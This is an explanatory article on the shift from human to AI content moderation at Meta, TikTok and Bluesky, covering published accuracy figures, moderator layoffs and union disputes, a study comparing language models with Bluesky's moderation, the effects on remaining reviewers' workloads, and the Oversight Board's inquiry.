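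In November Meta said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. For example, if reviewers wrongly removed 100 posts, the systems would wrongly remove 87, and if reviewers found 700 of 1,000 violations, the systems would find 770 and miss 230. Meta didn't say how often reviewers made mistakes or found violations, so the real numbers could be much better or worse than in these examples.

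The Financial Times had already reported the same two percentages. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the newspaper also reported that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. If the tests used Gemini, the results may not hold for Muse Spark.

Meta's regular statistics also show an improvement, mainly on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) states that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. Social Media Today reported that Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 were more than 90% and more than 87%. These figures cover all removals, whether by people or automated systems, but not the violations that Meta missed. Meta also credits language models with reducing nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to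 0.07–0.08% in half a year. Violent and graphic content became more common over the same period, which Meta attributes to world events.

Meta employees described a much worse situation to the Guardian on 25 November. They said that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the AI systems removed legitimate posts and handled nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one of the employees tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

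Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase fits the employees' account, but more people may simply have started reporting to the group, and the count does not show how many takedowns were wrong.

### Why the average can hide the hard cases

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints can both be accurate. Employees hear about the failures, so they learn what goes wrong but not how often. An average measures how often failures happen without showing what they are. In this hypothetical example, reviewers and a model each judge the same 1,000 posts.

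| | 900 easy posts | 100 hard posts | All 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by reviewers | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Mistakes by the model | 45 | 42 | 87 |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the hard posts. If most of the hard posts are in Arabic or Hindi, people who write in those languages get worse decisions while the average improves.

Giving the easy posts to the model and the hard ones to reviewers would lead to 73 mistakes, fewer than either makes alone. But the software would have to identify the hard posts, and models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. Meta could publish results for each language, and for posts on which its experienced reviewers disagreed, to show whether its own average hides such a problem.

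### TikTok's cuts

TikTok put more than 400 jobs in its London trust and safety team at risk in August 2025. According to LBC, it planned to use AI to scale up moderation, but also to concentrate the work in fewer sites. The moderators suspect that TikTok is also moving their jobs to countries where it can pay less. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, writes that TikTok and Meta are moving some of the work out of Ireland and Spain as they turn to AI. TikTok expected to have about 300 fewer staff in Dublin, even after creating 320 new posts, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

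Some of Meta's contractors cut jobs before its March announcement. Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). A union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it calls retaliation against workers who exercised their rights. Job losses among moderators are therefore a poor measure of how many a model has replaced.

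TikTok told MPs that its London cuts would make moderation more effective. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee replied that the company had shared neither its data nor a risk assessment, according to MLex's *UK committee accuses TikTok of secrecy about AI use in content moderation* (2025). In April 2026, TikTok (2026) sent the committee figures on misinformation. Of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, 93% had no views, up from 80.1% a year earlier. This is a real gain in speed but weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that instantly deleted every doubtful video would also score well.

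TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). The other 3% would be about 5.6 million videos, or 62,000 a day. This figure understates the moderators' work because it excludes videos they reviewed and left up.

The dismissed workers say TikTok wanted to stop them forming a union. TikTok announced the cuts seven days before a ballot on union recognition, according to Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London*. Three former employees have brought a claim for unfair dismissal and breach of trade union law, TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* reported in January 2026. Four workers have brought a second claim, which alleges that TikTok selected them for the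 cuts because they supported the union, according to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*. TikTok calls the allegations baseless and told Channel 103 that the changes were part of a global reorganisation.

Foxglove is a campaign group that supports the claimants, so it gives their side of the dispute. Its best evidence is internal documents from May 2025, which show that TikTok planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year because some content was too complex for automated tools. TikTok changed that plan within three months. The reason could have been the union or a new view of what AI could do, and a tribunal would need records from that summer to tell which.

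### Testing models on Bluesky's rules

Researchers can test models more openly on Bluesky, because anyone can download its posts and many of its moderation decisions. In September 2026 *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared several models with Bluesky's own moderation system on 4,000 posts. These included 1,000 random posts, 1,000 that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and 1,000 similar ones that it had not. The researchers used their own labels as the reference answers.

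Among the random posts, Bluesky's system found 12% of the harmful ones and flagged no harmless ones. Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the harmful posts, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. GPT-5.6 found 58%, and 31% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Fewer than 30 of the random posts were harmful, so the differences between the models are uncertain, but the gap between the models and Bluesky's system is too wide to be explained by the small number of harmful posts.

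The models were also fast and cheap. Gemma 4, which anyone can download, got through about 49 posts a minute, as many as 24 moderators would at 29 seconds a post. Gemini 3.5 cost at most $49 for all 4,000 posts, or 1.2 cents a post. The saving depends heavily on the wages of the moderators the model replaces. At 29 seconds a post, a moderator paid $15 an hour costs 12 cents a post, but one paid the $2.20 an hour that Kenyan moderators say they earned costs only 1.8 cents.

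The open models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and higher on the other posts. AC1 corrects for chance agreement and is less distorted than kappa when one answer is very common. When the researchers gave a model more or less of the policy, 95% to 96% of its decisions stayed the same.

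The researchers also asked the two models to quote the rules that supported their decisions. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%, though many of these may not have applied to any of the posts. The models cited much the same rules when they chose the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82), but their citations were less similar when they chose different ones (0.58). On posts that one called rude and the other safe, Gemma 4 tended to quote the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions to it. This pattern resembles a dispute between two moderators who read the same rule differently, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer.

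Two of the researchers then each chose the better decision for the posts where the models disagreed, with "both" and "neither" also allowed. Their kappa was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 when they had labelled the posts in the ordinary way. Agreement fell partly because choosing between two defensible labels is harder than spotting a violation. But if a company escalated a post to one reviewer whenever two models disagreed, the decision would often depend on who was on duty, so these posts need a panel or a clearer rule.

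The test has gaps that matter for edge cases. The models saw each post without the conversation around it, and no professional moderators took part. Models also did worst on the Reddit comments that divided human moderators, though those models were older or smaller.

### A harder queue for the people who remain

When a model takes the easy cases, the cases left for people are harder on average. In an earlier example, a moderator spent 20 seconds on each of 900 easy posts, which left 108 seconds for each of 100 hard ones. Without the easy posts, the moderator could review 267 hard ones at the same pace in the same eight-hour shift. If the employer kept the quota at 1,000, the moderator would have 29 seconds for each hard post instead of 108. Foxglove says that TikTok's London moderators sometimes had as little as six seconds for a video, which might not be enough to assess a possible threat.

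Accuracy targets also need to change. A moderator who is right on 98% of easy posts and 75% of hard ones scores almost 96% on the old mix of easy and hard posts, just above the 95% target that one Facebook contractor used. If the moderator reviews only hard posts, their score falls to 75%, even though they judge those posts as accurately as before.

The remaining work can become more or less disturbing, depending on which posts the model handles. Suppose 100 of a moderator's 1,000 daily posts are violent, and a filter clears 600 harmless ones. A quarter of the remaining posts are violent, so a moderator who still reviews 1,000 a day now sees 250 violent posts instead of 100. If the model instead decides 80 of the violent posts, as Meta intends for repetitive graphic content, the moderator sees 20. Those 20 are likely to be the posts whose context is unclear, which moderators have to look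 at longest.

A richer queue has one advantage, since people miss fewer violations when violations are common.

Neither Meta's announcement nor TikTok's letter to MPs gives figures on how the mix of cases, the time per case or moderators' exposure has changed. Employers could easily collect these figures by counting the disturbing items in each shift before and after a model takes over. The promise to spare reviewers is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without these figures.

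### What moderation gains and loses

Apart from reviewers' health, the strongest argument for using models is that they can work where moderators are scarce. Twitter had too few moderators to prevent much of the hate speech in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. An imperfect review may be better than none, but Meta's employees report the worst errors outside English, so the company needs to show how accurate the systems are in each language as well as how many languages they cover.

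Models are also more consistent than people. Crowdworkers in a two-week experiment changed about a quarter of their answers, though the texts were chosen for being contentious. But consistency makes a wrong decision more damaging. If one moderator mistakes a man's surname, Chamar, for an insult and removes a video about him, a colleague may leave the next one up. A model that makes the same mistake can remove every video about him.

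APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that weaker safety teams put people in the Global South at particular risk, because abuse that Meta failed to moderate has led to persecution offline before. It also cites the rise in hate speech on X after Elon Musk cut the company's safety staff. That comparison is less convincing because Musk also restored banned accounts and changed what the platform allowed, so it is unclear how much of the rise the staff cuts explain.

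Appeals are the main protection against a model's mistakes. Meta says users can still appeal and that people will make the final decision when it disables an account. It doesn't promise this for appeals over a single post. If a similar model reviews the appeal, it may well make the same mistake.

Reviewers' expertise is harder to replace than their labour. According to heise online, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so some moderators who lose their jobs may have helped build the system that replaced them. Appeals are valuable training examples because someone has already disputed the first decision. As models take over more of the review, fewer people label examples of new slang or new kinds of abuse, and a company that trains on its models' decisions risks repeating their mistakes in the next version. The remaining reviewers also have to judge whether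 the models are right, which is difficult for a team that has lost half its members.

The Oversight Board is now studying these questions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published in March, its co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the prospect of sparing reviewers the worst material, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

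The Oversight Board opened its inquiry on 1 October 2026 with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should escalate a case to a person, how appeals should work, and how outsiders can audit the results. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, so it knows more about the system than most critics do. But that access is confidential, so its report's usefulness to others will depend on how many of Meta's figures it can publish.
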